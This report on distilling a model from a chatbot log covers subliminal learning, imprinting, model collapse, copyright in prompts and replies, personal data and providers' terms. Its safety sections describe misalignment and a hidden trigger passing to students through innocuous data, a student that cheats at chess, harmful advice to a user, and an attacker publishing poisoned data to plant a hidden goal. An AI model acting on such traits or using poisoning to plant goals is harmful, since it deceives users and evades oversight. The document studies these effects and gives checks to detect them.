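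Learning from follow-ups requires generating almost no new text, since the student only recalculates probabilities for replies it already has. But the example log has no follow-ups, so its holder can't use this method. The sensible plan is to regenerate all the replies with an open-weight model, fine-tune the student on them, and add the student's own attempts only if enough prompts have checkable answers. Any personal details that users typed will still be in the prompts.

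## Side effects of training on generated text

A student model can learn more from a teacher model's replies than the skill its developer wanted. Some side effects are easy to see, such as a student giving the teacher's name as its own. Others come from text that would look fine to a careful reader.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the hidden kind of side effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026. They gave GPT-4.1 a standing instruction that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists.

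When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a copy with no favourite animal, did so 12% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The control shows that training on lists of numbers does not by itself produce the preference for owls.

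The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers, and it extended to harmful traits. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student trained on them still gave harmful answers. The Live Science article *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from this student's advice to a user who had complained about a husband.

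The trait passed mainly between copies of the same model. A Qwen student trained on GPT-4.1's numbers, for example, did not acquire the preference.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and training on the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's output then shifts by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output on that input, and the loss is the squared difference, the student's parameters change by

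Δ_S = α JᵀJ Δ_T

where α is the step size. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = α ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's change, on any input. If Δ_T was a gradient step that lowered the loss on the trait, the student's step lowers that loss too, unless the teacher's output on this input didn't change.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second. The teacher starts with both weights at 0. Training on the input (2, 1) moves them to 0.2 and 0.1, which raises its output on that input from 0 to 0.5. On an unrelated input, (1, 1), the teacher now outputs 0.3. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 and takes one training step on (1, 1) towards 0.3, with α = 0.5, ends with both weights at 0.15. Its output on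 (2, 1), which it was not trained on, rises from 0 to 0.45.

A student with starting weights of 0.3 and 0.4 would output 0.7 on the unrelated input. The same step would lower both weights by 0.2, reducing its output on (2, 1) from 1.0 to 0.4, the opposite of what the teacher learned. The step corrects every difference between the two models, of which the trait is only one.

The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed the whole process in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had three spare outputs, which the teacher's training ignored. The student learned to match only those outputs, on images of random noise, and still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. In 78% of its training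 steps, the student moved slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before.

The guarantee also weakens as the teacher's parameters move further from the starting point it shares with the student. Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that, with small image classifiers, students did better as the teacher's training strengthened, then worse once the teacher's parameters had changed a lot.

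A shared start helps but isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared versions of Pythia, a family of small research models. When teacher and student were the same version, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the versions differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training text, the share was 19% and the median increase was 0.8 points.

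Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo, another family of research models.

The training method also affects how strongly a student picks up its teacher's preferences. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after the smallest version of LoRA, even though LoRA changes much less of the model. LoRA is also the method a developer with a small budget is most likely to use.

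The holder of the example log can't download the commercial model, so they can't use its weights as the starting point for a student model. The risk of side effects is greater if the holder regenerates the replies with an open-weight model and then fine-tunes a copy of that same model on them.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how one simple trait, a favourite animal, passes from a teacher model to a student trained on its text. Instructing a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text builds a similar vector into the student. When such a vector could not make the model prefer an animal, as with raccoons and frogs, the preference didn't transfer.

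*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that are harder to reduce to one vector. In each experiment in the table, the teacher and student started from the same Qwen model.

| Trait | Teacher's text | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 11,000 answers to ordinary requests | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
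| Predicting a random network (R²) | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers | 0.27 for a linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Answering in French after a female name | 90,000 number lists | 0.0% after a male name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating in a chess environment | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The second row shows the strangest result. Dubiński and colleagues built a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. This function could not have been in any language model's training data, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then extended lists of words, and the researchers removed all digits and any words related to the task. The student trained on these lists predicted 38% of the variation in the network's outputs (R² = 0.38), more than any linear formula could.

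This student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. When Dubiński and colleagues trained another student on the sampled text alone, as someone with only a log would have to, R² was 0.00. That student still learned to answer with four whole numbers every time, compared with 0.1% of the time for the original model.

The figures for French and chess also come from matching probabilities. The French rule also transferred through sampled text, but only with 4.5 million number lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before ending at 8.5%. The letter-counting student is the most relevant to the example log because it learned from sampled text, using about as many replies as the log contains. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed near the starting level.

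The ability to count letters did not transfer to a different base model. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control answers, though it reached 80.9% after training directly on the task.

Blank and colleagues' account doesn't fully explain these results. On letter counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the best student was right 11.1% of the time, while a steering vector optimised for the task was never right.

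### Imprinting between different models

Some hidden transfers occur even between different base models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) started with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and used 22 short scenarios to make two altered versions, one more willing to risk human harm for a business goal and one less willing. The two versions and the original then answered science and reasoning questions. They kept only questions that all three could answer correctly, so the three training sets covered the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals.

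They trained students with other base models on each set. The table shows how often each model avoided harm on ManagerBench, where avoiding a stated risk to people means giving up a business objective.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Original | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on its answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on its answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

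Granite is the stronger evidence because it is an IBM model with no connection to Qwen. But when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, Granite students hardly differed from one another. The teacher's version also had no consistent effect on whether students refused plainly harmful requests.

Much of the signal was in the choice of ordinary words. At about 2% of positions, the two altered versions would have chosen different next tokens. There, the harm-accepting version tended to choose words such as "spread" and "rather", and the harm-avoiding one words such as "hold" and "outcome". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the loss, the gap between the two students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink the gap for Granite and barely changed it for Qwen2.5.

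Imprinting probably works differently from the owl experiment. Paraphrasing destroys the signal in number-style data, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), but imprinting survived when a third model rewrote every answer. Language models interpret cautious or reckless wording in much the same way, whatever weights they started from. Similarly, Feng and colleagues report that in earlier experiments where preferences passed between model families through ordinary answers, the filtered text had kept faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify.

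### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

CTGT's finance experiment had the opposite outcome. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which avoids or softens topics sensitive to the Chinese government, to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They asked both models matched pairs of questions, such as one about the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Across 76 political pairs, DeepSeek scored 45 points higher on the Chinese question than on the matched one. The gap for GPT-OSS was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after.

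CTGT sells distilled models to companies, so it has an interest in showing that distillation is safe. However, Semafor reports that the models CTGT ships to customers do not use Chinese models.

In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder, posting on the forum Hacker News as cgorlla, said this result was to be expected because the teacher and student had different starting weights and the training text contained nothing sensitive about China. In *Imprinting*, the base models also differed and the answers had nothing to do with the trait, so something else must explain why that trait transferred and censorship didn't.

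The amount of text is a likely reason. A commenter in the same discussion quoted CTGT's write-up as listing 176 training examples for one method and 181 for another, whereas Tang and Yen used more than 16,000 questions. The traits also differ, since a general attitude to risk can affect the wording of almost any explanation, while a habit of avoiding certain political subjects has little chance to show up in a calculation of bond prices.

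GPT-OSS improved just as much when trained on its own outputs as on DeepSeek's, so it may have learned very little of anything from DeepSeek. If so, the experiment can't show that DeepSeek's censorship is especially hard to pass on.

Training on text about the sensitive subjects does affect a model's answers. Fortune (2026) describes research in which further training on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state made Llama 2's answers more favourable to Beijing. CTGT's result is therefore reassuring about small sets of finance problems, but not about a general log in which the same teacher answers questions on politics and history.

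### Faults that show in the text

A log of chatbot replies usually includes some in which the model introduces itself. A student model trained on them may give the same name and maker, or offer to search the web when it can't. A developer can find most of these replies by searching for the provider's name, then correct or delete them.

Copied mistakes are harder to remove, and whether the student learns a mistake depends more on how often it is repeated than on the teacher's overall error rate. If a teacher gets 5% of dates wrong in a different way each time, no single wrong date appears often in the training data. But if it always gives the same wrong year for one treaty, the student learns that year like any fact. Comparing the teacher's answers with a different model's may expose such an error.

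Training on generated text can also produce a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. A base model does not reliably decline them, so a student built on one learns to decline mainly from examples in the log. A developer who deletes every refusal as a useless answer removes those examples. A student that starts as a finished chatbot already has safeguards, but Tang and Yen note from earlier work that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken them.

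Even training meant to restore safeguards can weaken them. Tang and Yen fine-tuned their students on replies from a public safety dataset, and the share of harmful requests that the Granite student answered rose from 9% to 64.5%. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies from the same source cut that share to 0.5%. The students had learned from the original teacher, which had no unusual disposition, so the increase came from the safety fine-tuning.

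### Repeated training on generated text

The side effects described so far come from one round of training. Another kind builds up when each model learns from text that the previous model generated. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small Meta model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. After nine generations, the model answered a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

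Rare content disappears first when models train on generated text. Suppose 1% of a model's suggestions for a cat's name are "Pixel". There is a 37% chance that "Pixel" doesn't appear in a sample of 100 suggestions. If it doesn't, a model that learns names only from that sample will never suggest it, and neither will later models that each learn only from the previous one's suggestions. Common names remain, so the replies still look normal even as they become less varied.

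The most severe version of this experiment replaced all the human text in every generation, which developers have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor. The experiment still led to predictions that AI would decline as generated text filled the web.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when generated text joins the human text instead of replacing it. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error after n rounds grows in proportion to n if each round's data replace the last. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

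c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where c is the error after the first round. After ten rounds, replacement gives an error of 10c and accumulation at most 1.55c, and the second figure never passes 1.65c however long the process continues. Each new batch is a smaller share of the collection, so its errors count for less. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

Model collapse is not a serious risk for someone who trains once on the example log. It could become one if they used the student to write the next training set and repeated the process. The simplest protection is to keep the original human text in the training set in every round.

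### Checks before training

The developer should first record the base models of the teacher and the student. If they match, switching to a student with a different base model removes most of the risk of subliminal learning. For a downloaded dataset, the record should include the base of the model that generated the text. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, warned in Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal and publish useful-looking data from it, which would pass the goal to any model with the same base that was fine-tuned on the data.

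Next, the developer should search the log for the provider's name, count the refusals, and read a sample of replies on subjects where the teacher has a known bias. If the teacher is still available, the developer should also run the same behavioural tests on it that will later be run on the student. Filtering out open mentions of a trait is worth doing, but the owl experiment shows that it isn't enough.

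### Checks after training

The best control for side effects is a second student trained in the same way on the same prompts, but with another model's replies. If both students refuse fewer dangerous requests after training, fine-tuning itself is probably the cause. If only one does, the cause is more likely its teacher's replies.

Direct questions can miss a trait that a student model has learned. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers, so they recommend testing both ways. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquire a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a test for one political bias should include similar biases.

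The number of test questions limits what a developer can find. A developer needs about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of replies. Behaviour that depends on a trigger is harder to catch. If 2% of the test prompts contained a female name, the student in *Beyond Owls* would answer in French about once in 200 prompts, and most testers would dismiss that as a glitch.

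Examining a student model's weights may help reveal hidden traits when evaluators don't know what to ask it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called weight lens and used it to identify the hidden trait of nearly every student they tested from the weights alone. These were known, simple traits such as favourite animals, so it is too early to rely on the method for anything subtler.

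More training may only partly repair a student that fails to avoid harm. Before any repair, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 16.6 points less often than the student of the original teacher. Training on both preferred and rejected replies cut the difference to 7.0 points. For the Qwen2.5 students, it cut the difference only from 14.6 to 12.8 points. Tang and Yen also found that replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's raised harm avoidance without a significant loss of accuracy. A developer who still has the prompts should therefore restart from the untrained student, using replies from another teacher.

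## Who owns the prompts and the replies

Asking who owns a chatbot's reply can mean asking whether anyone has copyright in it, who holds that copyright, or whether the reply copies somebody else's work. Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story, and the reply includes a page from a published children's book. In the United States, the part the model made up probably has no copyright for the user or the provider to own. But the book's author still has copyright in the copied page, and neither the user nor the provider can give anyone permission to use it.

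Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying a text, with exceptions such as fair use in the United States. It protects the way a text expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in it. Training a model involves copying the training text, so the holder of the example log needs to know whose copyright those copies might infringe. A contract can still forbid training on a text that has no copyright.

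### The human-authorship rule in the United States

American copyright requires a human author. The leading decision on AI is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture generated by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal.

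The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the court looked at how the act uses the word. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's family can inherit certain rights, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. These rules don't make sense for a machine, and the judges concluded that the act as a whole covers only human authors. They didn't treat any one of these features as essential. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote works that had copyright, although the law barred them from owning it.

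The judges left open whether the Constitution also requires a human author, which would limit what Congress could change. They also didn't decide whether Thaler himself was the author because he had built and used the machine, an argument he had failed to raise with the Copyright Office. The decision therefore covers works whose only claimed author is a machine, but doesn't settle the more common case of a user who types detailed instructions and claims to have written the result.

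The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeals court's decision therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the issue (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case*, 2026).

### Whether a prompt makes its writer the author of the reply

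The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control to be the authors of what an AI system generates.

The Office based this on cases in which one person gave instructions and another did the work. In one, a customer told a printer in detail how to rescale and reletter a set of maps. The customer was the author, because the printer had only carried out the instructions. In another, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. These suggestions didn't make the organisation an author, because the artist had decided how to carry them out. The Office thinks prompting is more like commissioning the sculpture.

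The U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The picture left out the highly detailed wood that the prompt also asked for and added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time. Chatbot replies vary in the same way, and the user doesn't control which version comes back.

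The U.S. Copyright Office says that revising a prompt many times doesn't make the user the author of the output. It compares this to rolling dice again until a good result comes up, and American copyright doesn't reward effort alone. The Office also doesn't accept that choosing the best result is enough. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave it the example of a shopper who goes into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and doesn't become the author of one by finding it.

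Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued that a user should be the author if the instructions are detailed enough for the result to reflect the user's conception. Their argument may be stronger for text than for pictures. Some opponents of protection had told the Office that turning words into an image always requires interpretation, but a text prompt and a text reply are in the same medium. A user who dictates a story scene by scene may supply some of its expression, but on the Office's view would have no claim to sentences the model chose.

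The Office's report doesn't bind the courts, and a case in Colorado is testing its position. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at a state fair. He told the Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Office would consider the work only if he gave up any claim to the AI-generated part, and he refused.

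Allen has compared Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In 1884, the Supreme Court accepted that a photograph could be copyrighted because the photographer had posed the subject and arranged the costume and setting. In its January brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) replied that Midjourney had made the image and that Allen had picked his favourite and revised it only modestly. The Office also argued that the system uses random noise, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The camera comparison seems weakest on this point, because a photographer who arranges a scene decides much of what appears in the picture.

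The case was still pending in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The Artificial Inventor Project, which supports claims to AI authorship, lists no events after January in its *Allen v Perlmutter* timeline. A win for Allen could give copyright to users who spent a long time shaping a reply. It would probably make little difference to the example log, where each user typed one 60-token prompt and accepted the reply.

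### Other countries

Most countries that have considered the question also require a human author, but they disagree about what the user has to do. The table is based on the U.S. Copyright Office's comparison of their positions as of January 2025.

| Place | Copyright without a human author | What can support a user's claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | The user's own text in the reply, creative edits or arrangement |
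| United Kingdom | Yes, under a special rule | Making the arrangements for the work's creation |
| China | No | Choice of prompts and later adjustments, in a 2023 ruling |
| European Union | No | Significant human input |
| Japan | No | Content of the prompts, number of attempts, selection, later changes |
| South Korea | No | Human changes, creative selection and rearrangement |

Britain is the exception because a 1988 law gives computer-generated works with no human author 50 years of copyright from the date they were made. The law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. For a chatbot's reply, this could be the user who asked for it or the company that built and runs the model. The British government began consulting on whether to abolish the rule in December 2024, so it may no longer be in force.

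In China, the Beijing Internet Court refused copyright protection in *Feilin v. Baidu* (2019) to a report that a legal database had generated automatically from a law firm's search. In 2023, the same court decided that a user had copyright in an image he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, which the court took as evidence of his own intellectual work. The U.S. Copyright Office gives such choices little weight. The two Chinese rulings are consistent if copyright depends on how much the user shaped the result. A reply to a single short question is closer to the report than to the image. The 2023 ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

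The European position comes more from governments than from judges. In answers to a 2024 questionnaire, EU member states agreed that only a person can be an author, and that copyright can cover generated material only if a person contributed significantly to it. A Czech court held the same year that an AI tool could not be an author. Neither sets a standard for how detailed a prompt has to be, so a user with a long and carefully revised prompt has a better argument in Europe than under the American report, but could still lose.

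A developer who works in several countries can't assume that a reply has the same legal status everywhere. The lighthouse story might have no copyright in the United States but belong to somebody in the United Kingdom.

### What a provider gives away when it assigns a reply

Many providers' terms assign the customer all the provider's rights in a reply, often with the words "if any". An assignment can only transfer rights that already exist. Thaler ran into this problem when he argued that he owned the picture as the machine's employer. As the D.C. Circuit recounts, the lower court rejected this argument because the picture had never been eligible for copyright, so the machine had nothing to transfer to him. Similarly, a provider that assigns an ordinary reply to an American customer probably has no copyright to transfer.

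Suppose a customer publishes the lighthouse story, and a stranger copies it into a training set. The assignment doesn't help the customer sue the stranger for copyright infringement, because the generated text probably has no copyright in the United States, but it does make it hard for the provider to claim the story later. The assignment could matter more in the United Kingdom, where the provider might be the legal author and so have a copyright to assign.

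The assignment also doesn't remove any limits the customer accepted in the rest of the contract, such as a ban on training competing models.

Providers have several likely reasons for not keeping ownership of replies. Business customers would hesitate to put a chatbot's text in their products if another company owned it. Keeping the rights would also be of little use in the United States, where they may not exist, and providers can restrict training by contract anyway. A provider that had claimed a reply as its own might find it harder to blame the user if the text contained a false accusation or a copied page. Models also often give many people nearly the same answer, so a provider that enforced its ownership could end up in disputes with its own customers.

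For the holder of the example log, the provider's strongest objection is therefore unlikely to be copyright in the replies. Other people could still claim copyright, as with the copied page in the lighthouse story, and an assignment from the provider can't cover their work. The holder should search the replies for long passages that match published text.

### Copyright in the prompts

Prompts usually have a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that a sufficiently creative prompt may be protected by copyright, whether or not the reply is. American courts require very little creativity, but a few ordinary words asking for a fact are too short to qualify. Many of the 60-token prompts in the example log are probably plain requests with little or no protection, while a poem or a carefully written character description could easily be protected.

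A prompt normally belongs to the person who wrote it. If an employee wrote it as part of a job, it usually belongs to the employer. If the user pasted in an article, the rights to that article belong to its author or publisher. A log of 10,000 conversations could therefore contain text owned by thousands of people, most of whom the log's holder can't identify.

These users keep their copyright when somebody copies or sells the log. In the United States, a transfer of copyright generally requires a document signed by the owner, so buying a log doesn't by itself transfer the copyright in its prompts. The users probably gave the original service permission to use their text, but that permission may not extend to whoever gets the log next. Posting a conversation publicly doesn't put it in the public domain either.

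Regenerating the log's replies with an open-weight model leaves the prompts in place. If the users who wrote them never agreed to their reuse, the dataset still contains stolen, or at least unlicensed, text. The prompts also have a stronger copyright claim than the replies being replaced. The new replies may still be worth having because they avoid the provider's restrictions on its own replies, but the developer needs to address the rights to the prompts separately.

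Deleting the prompts from a log doesn't remove all of the users' writing. The Office gives the example of someone who uploads a story in the first person and asks a system to rewrite it in the third person. The reply would still contain much of the original story, and the writer would keep the copyright in that material. The Office applied this principle to an image that the artist Kris Kashtanova made by giving an AI system a hand-drawn picture. It registered the image, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still clearly visible in it.

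Replies to editing or translation requests therefore need the same care as prompts. A holder who wants only text that no identifiable person owns should remove these conversations completely.

### Personal data in the prompts

The people described in a prompt have privacy rights even though the copyright belongs to its writer. Suppose a user asks for help rewording an email about a colleague's illness. The user may have copyright in the email, but the colleague, who may never have used the service, has a privacy interest in the medical details. The user's permission to copy the email doesn't give a developer the colleague's permission to use those details.

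In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person. A developer needs a legal basis for using it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the person, and stricter rules apply to health information. Removing the name may not be enough if the employer, job title and illness still point to one person. The reply may repeat these details, so the developer has to check both sides of the conversation. Masking the prompts during training doesn't solve the problem, since the developer still stores and processes them.

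A lawsuit in California shows how hard it can be to prove that users gave permission. On 13 October 2026, a mother sued OpenAI on behalf of her two children in a proposed class action over the company's collection of children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The family lives in Hawaii (Maxwell, 2026, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI took sensitive information from millions of young users without valid consent and used it to train its models (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*).

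Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that the children are 12 and 16. The complaint alleges that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking a button, and that OpenAI doesn't get effective parental consent. It also alleges that ChatGPT draws out health information, family details, photos and voice recordings. The family argues that OpenAI's terms of use are void for minors under California law, and it wants compensation for the value OpenAI gained from the data, including a stake in the company. No court had ruled on these allegations when Bot Mutiny published its report the day after the filing.

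The argument about void terms matters to anyone who gets a log from somebody else. A service usually relies on its terms to show that users allowed it to keep and reuse their messages. If those terms don't bind children, they give the service no permission to use children's conversations, and a later holder of the log is unlikely to have better permission. If 2% of the conversations in the example log came from children, that would be 200 conversations, and a reader couldn't reliably identify them from the text alone.

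Even reading a log can lead to a dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed another proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that people at outside companies reviewed millions of private conversations without users' consent. A developer who plans to read a sample of a log should therefore make sure the permission covers human review as well as training.

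### Three examples

The simplest case is a one-line prompt such as "Suggest a name for my cat." It is too short and ordinary to be protected by copyright in the United States, so a developer can copy it without the user's permission. If the user added a full name and home address, the prompt still wouldn't be protected by copyright, but it would contain personal data. The developer should delete those details because the student model doesn't need them to learn to suggest names.

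Copyright can protect a long original prompt. Suppose a user writes the first 900 words of a short story and asks the model to continue it. The user has copyright in the opening, and a developer who copies it needs permission or a legal exception such as fair use. In the United States, the user probably has no copyright in new sentences the model writes, but still has copyright in any of their own sentences that the reply repeats. In the United Kingdom, copyright might protect the continuation too.

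Heavy editing can give a person copyright in part of a reply. Suppose a user takes a 300-word reply, rewrites 200 words and reorders the rest. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's approach, the user has copyright in the rewritten passages if they are creative enough, and perhaps in the new arrangement, but not in the sentences the model wrote. Somebody else could copy one of the model's sentences, but not the whole edited text. Correcting a few spelling mistakes would not give the user copyright in any of the reply.

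The log normally contains only the reply as the model wrote it. If the user pastes the edited version back and asks for another check, the log records it as part of the prompt, although the model wrote a third of it. A developer who has only that message can't easily tell which sentences are the user's.

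## What terms of service and model licences allow

A user can own a chatbot's reply and still have agreed by contract not to train certain models on it. Ownership determines who can stop other people from copying the text, but the contract is a separate promise between two parties. An owner who trained one of those models on the reply would break that promise without violating anyone else's ownership of the text.

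Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which individual ChatGPT users accept, OpenAI gives the user any rights it has in the output, and the user agrees not to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

### Five providers compared

OpenAI's consumer terms took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* include the same ownership clause and ban. Businesses and developers have a separate agreement. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, also cover only individuals.

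Most of the table's content on Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek comes from an August 2026 review by the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees open-source software projects. Two entries have other sources. NanoGPT, a reseller of AI models, records who permits training on replies in its *Distillation Policy*, and lists DeepSeek's own service as permitting it. The entry on Google's ban on competing with it comes from *Live by the free-content-for-training sword*, a January 2025 essay that compared several providers' terms.

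| Provider | Who owns replies | Training the terms forbid | Models the ban covers | Consumer and business terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user | Using replies to develop competing models | Competing models | Same basic ban, with two exceptions for businesses |
| Anthropic | The user | Using the service to build competing products, including models | Competing models | Separate contracts, both with a ban |
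| Google | The user | Using replies to compete, and any training on replies that draw on Google Search or Maps | Competing models for ordinary replies, all models for search-based ones | Search limits apply to free and paid API use |
| xAI | The user | No ban that follows a reply to other people | – | Same for free and paid consumer accounts |
| DeepSeek | The user | None | – | Chat and API users must label replies they publish as AI-generated |

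The Apache review looked for restrictions that pass to other people, so it doesn't show whether xAI's customers have agreed to restrictions that bind only them. Anyone planning to train on replies from Grok, xAI's chatbot, should check xAI's terms for such restrictions first. Google may have changed its terms since January 2025.

OpenAI has different terms for business customers and consumers. It doesn't train on business customers' conversations unless they agree, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, found this rule unchanged in July. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement also made two exceptions to its ban. Customers could use output to develop a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell the model, and they could use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. According to ConductAtlas,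 the agreement now in force is dated 1 January 2026, so customers would need to check that it still has both exceptions.

Under Anthropic's terms for schools, customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, without Anthropic's approval. Its commercial terms have a similar clause. Unlike OpenAI's ban, which depends on what customers do with the replies, Anthropic's depends on why they use the service.

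### What counts as competing

OpenAI doesn't define "compete" in its consumer terms or in the May 2025 business agreement. A general chatbot clearly competes with ChatGPT. A model that sorts a shop's emails into orders and complaints doesn't seem to, but the exception for classifiers suggests that OpenAI thinks some classifiers might.

The range of competing models also grows as OpenAI adds products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover tools for coding, healthcare and personal finance. A bank's budgeting assistant that had no equivalent at OpenAI in 2023 might now count as a competitor.

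Customers have to follow OpenAI's general rules of use as well as their contract. A new version of these rules, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that part of the update covers using OpenAI's models or their outputs to train alternative models. A developer should read that part before relying on the word "compete" in the contract. If the policies conflict with the May 2025 business agreement, the agreement prevails.

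### Whether a ban on using output covers prompts

OpenAI defines input as what the user provides and output as what the service returns in response. Its ban on developing competing models mentions only output, so a dataset of prompts alone seems to fall outside it. OpenAI's terms for app developers support this reading. They bar developers from using "App Requests", the requests their apps receive from ChatGPT, to develop competing models, which suggests that OpenAI would have mentioned ordinary prompts if it had wanted to ban their use too.

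Deleting the replies doesn't always remove all output, though. If a user pasted a reply into a later message and asked for changes, the user's side of the conversation still contains that reply. A developer might also have used the replies to choose prompts, for example by keeping only those that ChatGPT answered well. This arguably uses output to develop the model, even if the chosen prompts contain no output themselves.

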